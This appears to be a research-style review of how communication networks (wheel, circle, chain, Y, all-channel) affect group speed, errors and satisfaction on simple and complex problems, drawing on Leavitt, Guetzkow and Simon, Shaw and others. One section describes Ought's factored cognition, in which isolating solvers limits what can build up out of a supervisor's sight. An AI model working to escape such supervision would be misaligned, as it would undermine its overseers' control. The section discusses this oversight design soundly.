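# Communication network structure and collective performance on simple and complex problems

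## Networks, kinds of task and measures of success

A communication network is the set of links that determines who in a group can send messages to whom. Researchers study how the pattern of links affects the speed and quality of the group's work. The field began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, when the psychologist Alex Bavelas proposed that a person's position in a network affects that person's influence on the group. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), a thesis that grew out of Bavelas's seminar, gives the example of a factory with five departments, where each department head needs the day's production figures from the other four. The superintendent could tell four of them to send their figures to the fifth, who would collate everything and send back a full report. He could also let all five write to one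 another, or have them pass a sheet along a line. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) lists all 34 distinct arrangements of links among five points, 21 of which allow a message to get from any point to any other.

People who build systems out of several language-model agents must choose how to connect them, and the older research gives them no simple rule. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes the best-known disagreement, in which sparsely connected networks did better on complex problems in a simulation, but networks with short paths did better on complex problems in a later experiment with people. Some of the confusion may arise because "centralized", "efficient" and "complex" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

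### Describing a network

In a diagram of a network, each member is a node and each channel between two members is a link. A path is a sequence of links that leads from one node to another, and the distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path. A path that returns to its starting point forms a loop. A connected network without loops is a tree. A tree with n members has n − 1 links, the fewest that can connect them all, so losing any link splits the group in two. Density is the number of links divided by the number of pairs of members. A five-person tree has four links and ten pairs of members, so its density is 0.4.

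Five networks recur in the research. In the wheel, the person at the hub is linked to the other four, who are not linked to each other. In the chain, the five are linked in a line. In the Y, a central member is linked to three others, one of whom is also linked to the fifth. The circle joins the two ends of the chain, and the all-channel network links every member to every other.

The average path length of a five-person network is the sum of every member's distances to the other four, divided by 20 because each of the five people has four others to reach. In the wheel, the hub is one step from everyone else, so its distances add up to 4. Each person on the rim is one step from the hub and two from each of the other three, so their distances add up to 7. The total is 4 + 4 × 7 = 32, and the average is 32/20 = 1.6. In the circle, each person is one step from two people and two steps from the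 other two, so the total is 5 × 6 = 30 and the average is 30/20 = 1.5.

| Network | Links | Density | Sum of distances | Average path length | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-channel | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Circle | 5 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wheel | 4 | 0.4 | 32 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 0.4 | 36 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| Chain | 4 | 0.4 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.17 |

The last column shows one of several indexes that Freeman defined. It is based on degree, the number of links a member has. To calculate it, we subtract each member's degree from the highest degree in the network, add up the differences, and divide the sum by the largest sum possible in a network of that size. In the wheel, the hub has degree 4 and the others have degree 1, so the differences add up to 12, the maximum for five people, and the index is 1. The index is 7/12 for the Y and 0 for the circle, where everyone has degree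 2.

Freeman introduced the index to settle a controversy that had run for some 25 years. One camp called a network centralized when all its members were close together, and the other when a single position dominated the rest. The circle and the wheel show that these are different properties. The circle has no centre but has slightly shorter paths, while in the wheel six of the ten shortest routes between pairs run through the hub. A network dominated by one position is therefore not necessarily faster than one without a centre. However, the circle has one more link than the wheel, and among networks with only four links the wheel has the shortest paths.

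Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, give the usual network-science definition of efficiency as roughly the inverse of average path length. Information crosses an efficient network in few steps, but efficiency does not measure the quality of that information. Density is a separate property, since the wheel and the chain have equal densities but quite different path lengths. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports separate effects for each. In networks of interpretive ability among artificial agents, on tasks that required finding new states in a complex landscape, density improved performance by 0.87 standard deviations, decentralization by 0.77 and shorter paths by 0.26.

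### Three kinds of task

In a pooling task, each member of a group holds only some of the facts, and the group must combine them to find the answer. Leavitt's experiment used a task of this kind. Each of five people held a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol common to all the cards. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* describes the same laboratory design as a small model of government and business, where people gather information, use it to make decisions and then issue orders.

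Now suppose the friends want the shortest road trip through ten towns. Each can plan a complete route alone, measure it, and try to improve it. This is a search task, in which every member has a whole candidate solution and can send it in a single message. Suppose instead that the five are translators who each translate a few chapters of a novel. This is a divided task, in which no one has a whole solution until someone combines the parts.

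Links serve a different purpose in each case. For the friends with diaries, a missing message leaves the answer incomplete, and hearing a fact late has no benefit. The route planners can work without messages, and messages can also do harm, because a planner who copies a better route improves but abandons a route that might have become even better. The translators need to write to each other only about details on which their chapters must agree, such as the spelling of a name or the tone of a character, and any further messages take time away from translating.

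Hemmatian and colleagues warn that a structure that helps with one task can hurt with another, and that a finding well established for one kind of task may be untested for another. They classify tasks as competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion or collective decision-making. This classification is sensible for social life in general but too coarse for this report, because studies of collective search and of pooled judgments both fall mostly under collective decision-making. Real jobs also combine different kinds of task. A team of doctors pools test results and symptoms, then searches for a diagnosis that fits them, and may divide the treatment among specialists.

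### What "complex" can mean

In the simplest sense, a task is complex when it involves many facts to collect or many operations to carry out on them. Adding up 500 receipts is more complex in this sense than adding up five. It takes longer and there are more chances for error, but every correct addition is progress towards the total.

A problem is also called complex when its solutions form a rugged landscape. Each possible solution is a spot on a map, the height of the ground is the solution's quality, and a small change to the solution is one step. A smooth landscape has one hill, so anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many peaks, most of them low. People planning the shortest road trip face a rugged landscape because, on some routes, swapping any two towns makes the trip longer. A planner who swaps two towns at a time and accepts only improvements gets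 stuck on such a route, even if a completely different order would be shorter.

A third meaning of complexity is that the parts of a task depend on each other. If the right wording of chapter two depends on a choice in chapter seven, the translators of those chapters cannot both finish without hearing from each other. *The effects of group adaptation on task performance* compared several patterns of dependence in a simulation where each agent had its own area of responsibility. When task complexity was low, performance was highest where no subtask affected another, and it fell when even one agent was influenced from outside its own area.

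These meanings overlap. Dependence between choices is one of the things that make a landscape rugged, and the NK model, a standard way to generate artificial landscapes, uses it to create ruggedness. But a task can be complex in one sense and not in another. The 500 receipts have many pieces and no false peaks, while a lock with three dials has few pieces but gives no sign of success until all three are right. In *Task complexity*, Wood distinguished component complexity (the number of pieces) from coordinative complexity (the relations between them), and added dynamic complexity for tasks that change while people work on them.

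Experiments seldom vary the number of components, the interdependencies between them and the ruggedness of the landscape separately. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) defines complexity by the first two, and its participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. The easy version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, such as a pair who could not share; the hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers could rank versions by how long a computer program needed to find the best assignment, which is more reliable than impressions of difficulty. But the harder version has both more components and more constraints, and the task's landscape is rugged to begin with, so a difference in results could come from any of these. The claim that sparse networks suit complex problems is ambiguous in the same way. An argument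 about false peaks gives no reason to expect sparse networks to do well on a task that is complex only because it involves a long list of facts.

### Measures of success

The obvious measures for a pooling task are time, messages and errors, but even these can conflict. Leavitt calculated the limits before running his experiment. Gathering all the information at one person takes at least n − 1 messages, and sending the answer back out takes another n − 1, so five people need at least eight messages in any network. If each message takes one unit of time, five people on a circle can all know the answer after three units by exchanging information with their neighbours, but this takes 14 messages. If they instead leave one link unused and send everything to one person, they need only eight messages but take five units. Real groups did not perform like the ideal ones (Leavitt's circles, at their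 fastest, were slower than his wheels), but the trade-off between messages and time is part of the task itself.

Leavitt counted wrong answers that members later corrected separately from those that stood at the end, and he calculated solution times from correct trials only. Times calculated this way can make a network look very good when its groups are either quick or wrong, because the wrong trials are left out. He also recorded how satisfied the members were.

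Search tasks need other measures because there may be no moment when the problem is solved. Researchers can measure the best solution held by any member of the group or the average quality of all members' solutions, and they can measure either one early or late. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Five people on an all-channel network and five on a chain plan road trips, and each plan gets a score out of 100.

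| Time | All-channel, average | All-channel, best | Chain, average | Chain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 | 70 | 54 | 66 |
| 30 minutes | 74 | 74 | 72 | 88 |
| 60 minutes | 75 | 75 | 88 | 88 |

On the all-channel network, everyone sees the best route so far at once and copies it, so all five work on improving the same route. On the chain, routes spread slowly and people keep working on their own, most of which are poor. After ten minutes, the all-channel group is ahead on both its average route and its best one. After half an hour, it still has the better average, but someone on the chain has found a much better route. By the end of the hour, that route has spread along the chain, and the chain is ahead on both measures. Which network a researcher would recommend therefore depends on when they measure the results. With different numbers, the chain might never catch up, and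 experiments are needed to find out whether groups of real people behave this way.

The gap between best and average also appears in published research, not only in invented tables. According to *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), people who influence one another while solving a problem reach a higher average quality than people working independently, but a lower maximum. The maximum matters to a company that will build only one design, while the average matters to a health service in which every doctor acts on their own judgment. Almaatouq and colleagues used other measures: score, duration, and score divided by duration, which they call efficiency. Efficiency in this sense describes a performance and is unrelated to path length.

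The crossing lines in the table reflect a distinction that March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, made standard between exploration, which is trying new possibilities, and exploitation, which is using and refining the best one already known. Both draw on the same time and effort, and the returns from exploration are less certain and come later, so organizations that learn from experience tend to drift towards exploitation. March illustrated the danger with a simulation of 50 people and an organizational "code" of official beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. People adopted beliefs from the code, and the code was updated from the beliefs of people who had more of the facts right than it did. When people adopted the official beliefs slowly, the organization usually ended up with more accurate beliefs, because the code could be improved only by drawing on people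 who still disagreed with it. The people never influenced each other directly, so the model is in effect a wheel with the code at the hub, and the variable that mattered was how fast people copied the code.

### Decomposition trees and the supervision of AI

A decomposition tree is a network in which one solver splits a question into subquestions and other solvers answer them separately, each reporting only to the solver who asked. Factored cognition is the attempt to solve hard problems entirely by splitting them in this way into many small pieces of thinking, each done with little context. Ought (2018), a non-profit research organization, described a version in which a person gets a question, a notepad and perhaps 15 minutes, and may pass subquestions to other people who work under the same limits. To find 347 × 6, for example, one person asks three others for 300 × 6, 40 × 6 and 7 × 6,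 which they can work out without talking to each other, and then adds up 1,800, 240 and 42.

Ought was interested in this arrangement because it worried about training AI systems on results alone. Whether a system is trying to do what people want depends on how it reaches decisions, which training on results leaves unobserved. If a system instead learned to imitate small steps of reasoning that people endorse, any bad outcome would have to come about through a series of endorsed steps. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point. The approach relies heavily on isolating the solvers. Each sees only a question and the answers to their own subquestions, and soon leaves, so no state can build up out of a supervisor's sight.

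Isolating solvers is also a choice of network, and a sparse one. If a question has three subquestions, each with three more, and each question has its own solver, then 13 solvers share 12 of 78 possible links, with an average path length of about 2.8. Two solvers at the bottom of different branches are four links apart. If one discovers something that bears on the other's question, the finding has to be passed up to the top, where a solver with little context must recognize that it matters and send it down as part of a new question. A direct link between the branches would be quicker, but a supervisor would then have to follow the messages on that link too.

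How much this hurts performance depends on how far hard thinking can be divided into independent pieces, which Ought treated as an open question. The tree can in principle run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, the difficulty must be in finding the right algorithm through short tasks. Ought's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader has built up concepts by working through the earlier exercises, but nobody in the tree has had more than 15 minutes.

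## Laboratory experiments on simple problems

Bavelas first approached the subject mathematically. In 1948 he described a group as a set of cells joined by connections, and used the distances between cells to determine which positions were central and which were peripheral. According to *The effects of changes in patterns of communication* (Cohen, 1959), in a second paper in 1950 he proposed a question for the laboratory, whether groups would do significantly better in one network than in another when both allowed them to complete the task. Leavitt tested this in his thesis and published the results as an article in 1951.

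### Leavitt's experiment

One hundred undergraduates took part in twenty groups of five, with five groups for each of four networks. The members of a group sat around a circular table, separated by partitions that hid them from one another. They could not talk, but they could pass written cards through slots, and the experimenter created each network by blocking some of the slots. Each booth had cards of its own colour, so people knew who had written each message. Each group solved fifteen problems in about fifty minutes. Participants were told that their group was competing with other groups and that the important thing was to be quick.

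Each problem used the same six symbols. Every card showed five of them, and each person's card lacked a different one, so only the sixth symbol, the answer, was on all five cards. A person's own card ruled out one symbol, and even four cards left two candidates, so nobody could be sure of the answer without information from all five. The task therefore consisted almost entirely of pooling information. People threw one of six switches when they thought they had the answer, and the trial ended when all five had done so, whether or not they were right.

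The four networks were the circle, the chain, the Y and the wheel. The last three are the only trees (connected networks without loops) that five people can form. If the best-connected member of a five-person tree has four links, the tree is a wheel; if three, a Y; and if two, a chain. The experiment therefore compared every possible five-person tree with one network that contains a loop, the circle. Freeman later listed 21 connected five-person networks. Leavitt did not test the other 17, which all contain loops.

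### What was possible in theory

The minimum of eight messages is the same for every network, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Time does give a reason. In Leavitt's calculation, people write one message at a time. A fact that one person knows can then reach at most two people after one unit, four after two units and eight after three, so a group of five needs at least three units. The circle can reach this limit. Call its members A, B, C, D and E, in order around the loop:

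1. B and C exchange what they know, D and E do the same, and A sends to E.
2. A and B exchange, C and D exchange, and E sends to A, who now has all five cards.
3. B and C exchange again, as do D and E, and now everyone has all five.

The circle needs three time units, with five messages in the first, five in the second and four in the third, for a total of 14. In the wheel, the hub can receive all four other cards in the first unit but must then write four separate replies, so the wheel needs five units. The chain also needs five, and the Y needs four. If people worked like this, the circle would be the fastest of the four networks, but it would use six extra messages.

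### What the groups did

The results were the opposite. The table gives averages for the five groups in each network. The rows for speed and messages use only each group's best correct trial.

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible time (units) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
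| Errors in all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Errors left uncorrected, all trials | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel and circle groups differed most clearly in how many messages they sent. Every wheel group solved at least one problem with the minimum of eight. Even on their trials with the fewest messages, the circle groups sent between 16 and 27. That is more than the 14 needed for the three-unit solution, the fastest method, yet they were still slow.

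The evidence on speed is weaker. On the last trial, correct solutions took 21 to 46 seconds in the wheel, 50 to 96 in the circle, and 28 to 220 in the chain. Leavitt felt that he had not really tested the networks for speed, because groups spent most of each trial writing and passing cards, and one dropped card could hide any effect of the network. Only one measure of speed, each group's fastest correct trial, showed a statistically significant difference, with the wheel faster than the circle. On that measure, the chain was slightly slower on average than the circle, although a chain group had the fastest trial of the experiment, at 19 seconds.

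The error figures also have to be read carefully, because one group distorts the wheel's average. Some people had noticed that it was quicker to write down the one symbol missing from their card than the five symbols on it. In that group, the person at the hub did not realize this, mistook the missing symbols for answers and passed them around. The group accounted for 34 of the 49 errors made by the five wheel groups. It cleared up the confusion after a few trials, and Leavitt considered the last eight trials more representative. In those trials, the Y and wheel groups made almost no errors, while the circle groups still averaged 7.6.

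Circle groups corrected 61.4% of their errors, while the averages for the chain and the Y imply about 37% and 38%. (The wheel's averages imply a still higher rate, about 78%, but the confused group dominates them.) Every wrong symbol was missing from exactly one card, so one person could always see that a wrong answer was impossible. Circle members sent 24 messages pointing this out, about 29 for every 100 errors, compared with 10 for every 100 in the chain. Leavitt's explanation was that people on the edge of a centralized network come to see their job as sending information and waiting, so they accept whatever answer comes back. Still, the circle groups made so many errors that they ended with as many uncorrected ones as the chain groups and more than the others.

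His counts do not show who made the original mistakes. If the hub of a wheel misreads a card, most of the others will reasonably throw the wrong switch too, so one mistake is counted as four or five errors. In a circle, several people work out the answer for themselves, which gives more chances to make a mistake and to discover one.

Leadership and satisfaction depended strongly on position. All 23 wheel members who named a leader chose the person at the hub. In the circle, only 13 people named a leader, and their choices included every position. The people at the hubs rated their enjoyment of the job at an average of 97 out of 100, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 42.5. Circle members enjoyed their jobs more on average than wheel members, but they thought less of their groups. Seventeen circle members said their group could improve through better planning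 or organization, compared with only three wheel members.

Other experiments from the same period fit the main pattern. According to Cohen, Sidney Smith, a colleague of Leavitt's, asked groups to find which coloured marble they all had. With plain marbles the wheel was again the fastest and the circle the slowest, but the wheel lost this advantage when the marbles were hard to describe. Claude Flament, working in France, also found that groups took more time, sent more messages and made more errors as networks became less centralized.

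### Why the circle was slow

The calculation of three time units failed partly because the unit was too crude. People at a hub could prepare several cards and push two through the slots at once, instead of writing and sending one reply at a time. The wheel benefits most from this because four of its five units consist of replies. More importantly, nobody in the circle followed the three-step plan. Circle members most commonly told Leavitt that they just sent messages until they received an answer or could work one out. The plan requires five people to send the right messages in the right order, which they could hardly have done without understanding their network. Only one circle member gave a complete description of the network afterwards, compared with 16 wheel members.

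The wheel groups did not need a plan because, however the members begin, the hub is always the first to have all five cards. Information from one outer member can reach another only through the hub, and the outer members soon notice that answers always come from the same person. In the chain, the middle person gets the answer first or at the same time as a neighbour, so the roles take longer to become clear. In the circle, anyone may be first, and this may change from one trial to the next. Wheel groups had usually settled on sending information to the hub by the fourth or fifth trial. The Y groups took a little longer and the chain groups longer still, and the circle groups never settled on a consistent method.

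Leavitt concluded that centrality explained the differences. Following Bavelas, he calculated a member's centrality by dividing the sum of all distances in the network by the sum of that member's distances to the others. For the wheel this gives 32/4 = 8 for the hub and 32/7, or about 4.6, for everyone else. He then added up how far each member's centrality fell below that of the most central member. The totals are 0 for the circle, 7.4 for the chain, 9.8 for the Y and 13.6 for the wheel, and most of his results follow this order. Average path length would order the networks differently, with the circle first and the chain last.

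The differences among the three trees support his choice. The chain has no loop, like the Y and the wheel, but at their fastest its groups were about as slow as the circle groups, and they left about as many errors uncorrected. So the loop can't be all that mattered. The circle differed clearly from all three trees only in the number of messages. An obvious explanation is that a fact can travel around both sides of the circle and reach someone twice, while a tree has only one route between any two members.

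However, centrality has a weakness as an explanation. Everyone is equally central in both the all-channel network and the circle, so the index is 0 for both. If groups organize because some members are more central than others, these two networks should produce similar behaviour, even though members can write to anybody in the all-channel network and to only two people in the circle.

### The cost of getting organized

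Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon compared these two networks and the wheel in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). They distinguished between carrying out the task and getting organized to do it. A group carries out the task by sending facts, asking questions and passing on the answer. It gets organized by settling who will collect the facts, who will relay them and who will wait. Guetzkow and Simon hypothesized that restrictions on communication mainly make it harder to get organized.

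They changed Leavitt's procedure to keep these activities apart. As Cohen describes it, members of their five-person groups could send only coded information about the problem during a trial, but between trials they could write about anything to the members they were linked to in the network. In Leavitt's experiment, the groups were racing, so suggesting how to work used up time. His circle groups sent only 15 messages about organization in the whole experiment, while the wheel groups, which needed them less, sent 45.

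The all-channel network is useful for testing the hypothesis because it contains every other network. Its members can choose a hub, ignore six of their ten links and work like a wheel. The wheel groups were the fastest, the all-channel groups came second and the circle groups were the slowest. If a network only limited how the task can be carried out, an all-channel group would have no reason to be slower than a wheel group. However, the groups also differed in how hard it was to form a stable organization, which was easiest in the wheel and hardest in the circle. An all-channel group has to agree which of five equally suitable people will be the hub. A circle group has to agree on this and also arrange relays, because the hub has no direct link to two of the others. Its members have to pass any proposal for such an arrangement around the circle too.

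According to Shane (1976), in *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks*, Guetzkow and Simon argued that the wheel, circle and all-channel networks do not differ in their best possible times once groups have had the chance to develop the most efficient way of working. This is plausible because, measured in Leavitt's units, an all-channel group that works as a wheel and a circle group that works as a chain need no more messages or time than a wheel group.

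In Leavitt's fifteen trials, a wheel group settled down and then worked smoothly, but a circle group spent the whole session looking for a method. His comparison is therefore largely between groups that had finished organizing and groups that had not, and it does not show that a circle is a worse network for people who know how to use it. A footnote in the thesis supports this reading. Leavitt reports that when the incentive was to save messages instead of time, both circle and chain groups solved problems with the fewest possible messages. The network did not require the extra messages in the main experiment, which came from how people chose to work under time pressure.

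In Cohen's account of Guetzkow and Simon's results, the circle groups were more stably organized than the all-channel groups but slower, so stability did not always go with speed. Speed corresponded more closely to how much members' roles differed, which was most in the wheel, less in the all-channel network and least in the circle.

Guetzkow and William Dill extended the idea in 1957 with twenty groups that worked in a restricted network during each trial but could use every channel between trials. If the restrictions hurt performance by preventing people from planning, these groups should have done as well as all-channel groups. According to Cohen, Guetzkow and Dill concluded that people in a tightly restricted network learn their roles locally, from what happens to their own messages. With more freedom, they have to think of an arrangement and plan it. Understanding the network is necessary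 for this but not sufficient, because somebody must also make a specific proposal and pass it on to the others. Neither process helps the circle much, because it does not push people into roles as the wheel does and its members are less interchangeable than those of an all-channel group.

### Long practice

Marvin Shaw, another psychologist who ran many of these experiments, objected that the evidence shows only a correlation between organization and speed. Fast groups might become organized because they already work well. Shane cites a 1958 series of experiments by Schein that supports this objection. By the end, efficiency and organization were perfectly correlated, but the groups had become efficient first. Conversations with participants in Cohen's experiments also support it, since many of them did not fully understand their network, the best way to use it or their own role. They may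 have improved by repeating whatever had worked, without a real plan.

A longer experiment can test the claim about equal limits, regardless of which came first. Burgess (1968) had four-person groups in circles and wheels solve 800 problems each, with rewards and penalties for performance. Shane reports that the two networks eventually reached similar steady rates of work. The wheels took 200 to 300 trials and the circles 500 to 600. By that standard, Leavitt's fifteen trials covered only the very beginning of the learning process, even for the wheel groups, which seemed to have settled down.

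Shane used a computer simulation to extend the comparison to the all-channel network. His four simulated members started identical and became more likely to repeat messages and channels that had led to quick solutions. The circle and the all-channel network reached similar solution rates, but the all-channel network did so after fewer solved problems. This agrees with Guetzkow and Simon, but it is weaker evidence than the Burgess experiment because Shane built this kind of learning into the model. An earlier simulation, described in *Simulating Communication Network Experiments*, gives some reason for caution because it imitated people well in a five-person chain and fairly well in a six-person Y, but failed on a more complex six-person network.

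Even if two networks eventually reach the same steady rate, the time they take to reach it can matter a great deal in practice. In Leavitt's factory example, five department heads exchange production figures once a day. If they learned at the rate of Burgess's groups, they would need about a year of working days to reach a steady rate in a wheel and more than two years in a circle.

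## Laboratory experiments on harder problems

In the symbol task, the person at the hub of a wheel has very little to do beyond learning what is on the other four cards, finding the symbol everyone has, and sending out the answer. From 1951 onwards, several researchers kept Leavitt's idea of fixed networks but gave groups problems that were harder to discuss or solve. On these problems, the wheel usually lost its advantage and often did worse than other networks.

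### Words, sentences and anagrams

George Heise and George Miller replaced the written cards with an intercom and added noise to the line. Cohen describes three experiments that they published in 1951, all with the same five three-person networks. Some of these networks had one-way channels, so a member could hear someone without being able to reply. With only three people, the chain is the same network as the wheel, because the person in the middle is a hub, and the circle is the same as the all-channel network.

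In the first experiment, each person had an incomplete list of words, and the group had to reconstruct the full list. As noise increased, groups in every network spoke more words, made more errors and took longer, and the differences between networks grew. In the second, each person had different parts of a 25-word sentence. The results were much the same, except that the chain did better than the circle. Heise and Miller suggested that this problem had a looser structure and depended more on coordination, which a person in the middle can presumably provide. In the third experiment, the group had to form as many words as possible from the letters of a given word. Intense noise made people speak less, but no network did systematically better than another.

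People can solve anagrams alone, so a network that carries messages badly does little harm to their performance. Heise and Miller concluded that networks differ most when a group cannot finish its problem without communicating successfully. Their sentence experiment is also evidence against a simple rule that harder problems favour decentralized networks, since the centralized network performed best on this less structured task.

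### Marbles that are hard to describe

Noise can also come from the words people choose, as when one person calls a marble "greenish with a white swirl" and another calls it "cloudy blue". In Sidney Smith's experiment, four groups in each of three networks (circle, chain and wheel) solved fifteen problems with plain marbles and then fifteen with mottled ones. The change slowed the wheel groups least at first, but they were no longer faster by a statistically significant margin. Circle groups steadily reduced their errors until, in the last five trials, they made no more than they had with plain marbles. Chain groups improved less, and wheel groups continued to make many errors.

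In 1953 Josiah Macy, Lee Christie and Duncan Luce published a similar experiment with five-person groups. They added the pinwheel, a network of one-way channels, and told some wheel groups about their errors after each trial. The table gives Cohen's summary of the results for mottled marbles.

| Network | Feedback about errors | Learning | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Yes | Fast | Good |
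| Wheel, told of errors | Yes | Slow | Fair |
| Pinwheel | Yes | Some at first | Poor |
| Chain | Slight | None | None |
| Wheel, not told | None | None | None |

Only wheel groups received reports from the experimenters, so the feedback in the circle presumably came from members' own messages. To do well with mottled marbles, a group has to agree on names for them, which requires noticing when two people use different names for the same kind of marble. Several people compare descriptions in a circle, whereas an outer member of a wheel sees only the answer that the hub sends back, even when the hub has misunderstood that member's description.

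The comparison between the two kinds of wheel is the most informative because both have the same network. The wheel groups learned only when they were told about their mistakes, and even then they learned more slowly than the circle groups. Part of the wheel's weakness was therefore a lack of feedback, which someone designing a group can supply without adding links.

### Arithmetic

Leavitt's five-person wheels had been faster than his circles, but Shane notes that in Marvin Shaw's four-person groups the circles were somewhat faster. Shaw started from this contradiction and suspected that the results differed because his problems were harder.

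Hiltz (1975), in *Communications and Group Decision-Making*, gives an example of the kind of problem used in these experiments. A small company is moving to another building and wants to know how many trucks it needs to move everything in one trip. It owns 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters, and a truck can carry 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters. In a group of three, each member would usually get two of these six facts. The desks fill four trucks, the typewriters one and the chairs not quite two, so the answer is seven.

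The problems Shaw called complex are complex only in that the group has more facts to collect and more operations to carry out on them. Mottled marbles add ambiguity, but neither task has false peaks. In both, the group is still pooling scattered facts, so we cannot learn from these experiments which network is best for searching a rugged landscape.

To test his suspicion, Shaw ran twelve groups in the wheel and twelve in the circle, half of each on symbols and half on arithmetic. According to Hiltz, the circle groups solved the arithmetic problems faster and more accurately. Cohen, a little more cautious, reports that trends and higher-order interactions (effects that depend on several factors at once) supported the hypothesis, with only six groups for each combination of network and task.

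In a larger experiment, Shaw gave arithmetic problems to 90 four-person teams. The teams worked in a wheel, a circle or a "slash" (a circle with one diagonal link). In half of them, some members started with more of the facts than others. The more central a person was, the sooner they finished, the more items they passed on and the higher their morale. Extra facts at the start had much the same effect as a more central position. So the person in the centre still had an advantage on arithmetic, even if a wheel group as a whole did not.

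### Shaw's review

In 1964 Shaw summarized 18 experiments from several countries. He put the wheel, chain and Y on one side and the circle and all-channel network on the other, and counted which side came out ahead each time a study reported a difference between averages. Hiltz reproduces his counts:

| | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized faster | 14 | 0 |
| Decentralized faster | 4 | 18 |
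| Centralized sent more messages | 0 | 1 |
| Decentralized sent more messages | 18 | 17 |
| Centralized made more errors | 0 | 6 |
| Decentralized made more errors | 9 | 1 |
| No difference in errors | 1 | 3 |
| Centralized more satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Decentralized more satisfied | 7 | 10 |

The simple problems were to identify symbols, letters, numbers or colours. The complex ones were arithmetic, word arrangement, sentence construction and discussion.

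The results for speed and errors reverse between simple and complex problems. Across both kinds of problem, however, decentralized groups sent more messages in 35 of 36 comparisons and were more satisfied in 17 of 19. An organization that pays for every message might therefore still prefer a wheel for complex problems, even though it takes longer.

These counts ignore how large each difference was and whether it was statistically significant. The 36 comparisons of time come from at most 18 experiments, so many of them are not independent, and the score of 18 to 0 is weaker evidence than it looks. The zero is also hard to reconcile with Heise and Miller's sentence experiment, unless the chain's advantage there was in something other than time. Shaw also grouped the circle with the all-channel network, which obscured the differences between them.

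### Saturation and independence

Shaw explained the reversal by two processes, saturation and independence. Saturation occurs when incoming messages, outgoing messages and the demands of the task overload a position. Independence is a member's freedom to act without restrictions from the network, and it affects performance through motivation.

Counting messages shows how a hub becomes saturated. On the symbol task, the hub of a five-person wheel needs only four incoming messages, because the outer members have nothing to tell each other. If a problem is hard enough that each person has one thing to tell or ask each of the others, there are 20 messages. In the all-channel network, these go directly to their recipients, and everyone receives four. In the wheel, the hub receives the four meant for it and the 12 that the outer members send each other, for a total of 16. The next table extends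 this count to all five networks, counting a relayed message each time someone receives it.

| Network | Received by all members | Received by the busiest member | Received by the least busy member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-channel | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Circle | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Chain | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Y | 36 | 14 | 4 |
| Wheel | 32 | 16 | 4 |

The circle and the wheel use almost the same total number of messages, but the hub receives half of all the messages in the wheel. If each message takes ten seconds to read, a circle member needs one minute and the hub needs two minutes and forty seconds, while the outer members mostly wait. If they become impatient and ask what is happening, those questions also go to the hub. A hurried hub makes more mistakes, and nobody else has all the facts needed to catch them. The hub could combine several messages into one, but would have to understand them first,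 which is more work.

The four networks that Leavitt tested rank in the same order by how busy their busiest member is as by total centrality, with the circle lowest and the wheel highest. So passing everything through one person both lets the wheel organize quickly and overloads its hub.

The load rises quickly with group size. With n members, the hub of a wheel receives (n − 1)² messages in each round, compared with n − 1 for each member of an all-channel group. Walker's 1954 experiment compared these two networks on arithmetic, in groups of three, four and five. Hiltz reports that larger groups were less efficient and less satisfied, and that the all-channel groups did better at every size. She expected the all-channel network to lose this advantage in groups of fifteen or twenty, perhaps to two wheels joined at their hubs. But in a group of twenty, each of those hubs would receive 271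 messages in a round, compared with 19 for an all-channel member. Her guess could be right only if the hubs condensed what they passed on, or if most members had little to say to each other.

The outer members of a wheel have little independence, since they send in facts and wait for the hub to decide what to do next. Reviewers of these experiments argued that people want achievement, recognition and autonomy, and that those who get none of these become bored and then work more slowly and less accurately. This should happen on both easy and hard problems, which fits the counts for satisfaction. The wheel's quick organization can outweigh the effect of boredom on easy problems, but on hard ones saturation adds to that effect and the wheel falls behind.

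Shaw also turned independence into an index and argued that it fitted his data better than centrality. Murray Glanzer and Robert Glaser, whose reply Cohen quotes, objected that Shaw had not shown how much better it fitted when both measures were fitted with equally complex curves. They doubted that a closer fit could make up for losing the simplicity of centrality. An experiment that changed the hub's workload without changing the network would test saturation more directly.

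### Who decides

Mulder objected in two 1960 papers that a group's decision structure, which determines whose conclusions the others accept, matters more than its communication network. Some of his circle groups developed highly centralized decision-making, and they were faster than wheel groups that had not. He thought a network affects performance through the decision structure that the group develops within it.

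This is hard to reconcile with the idea of saturation, because a circle group that lets one person decide should overload that person too. But the other members can do some of the arithmetic before that person decides. In the truck problem, a neighbour who has collected the four facts about desks and typewriters can report "five trucks" in one message, whereas sending the facts separately might take four messages.

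Shaw replied to Mulder as he had to Guetzkow and Simon, that the evidence showed only a correlation.

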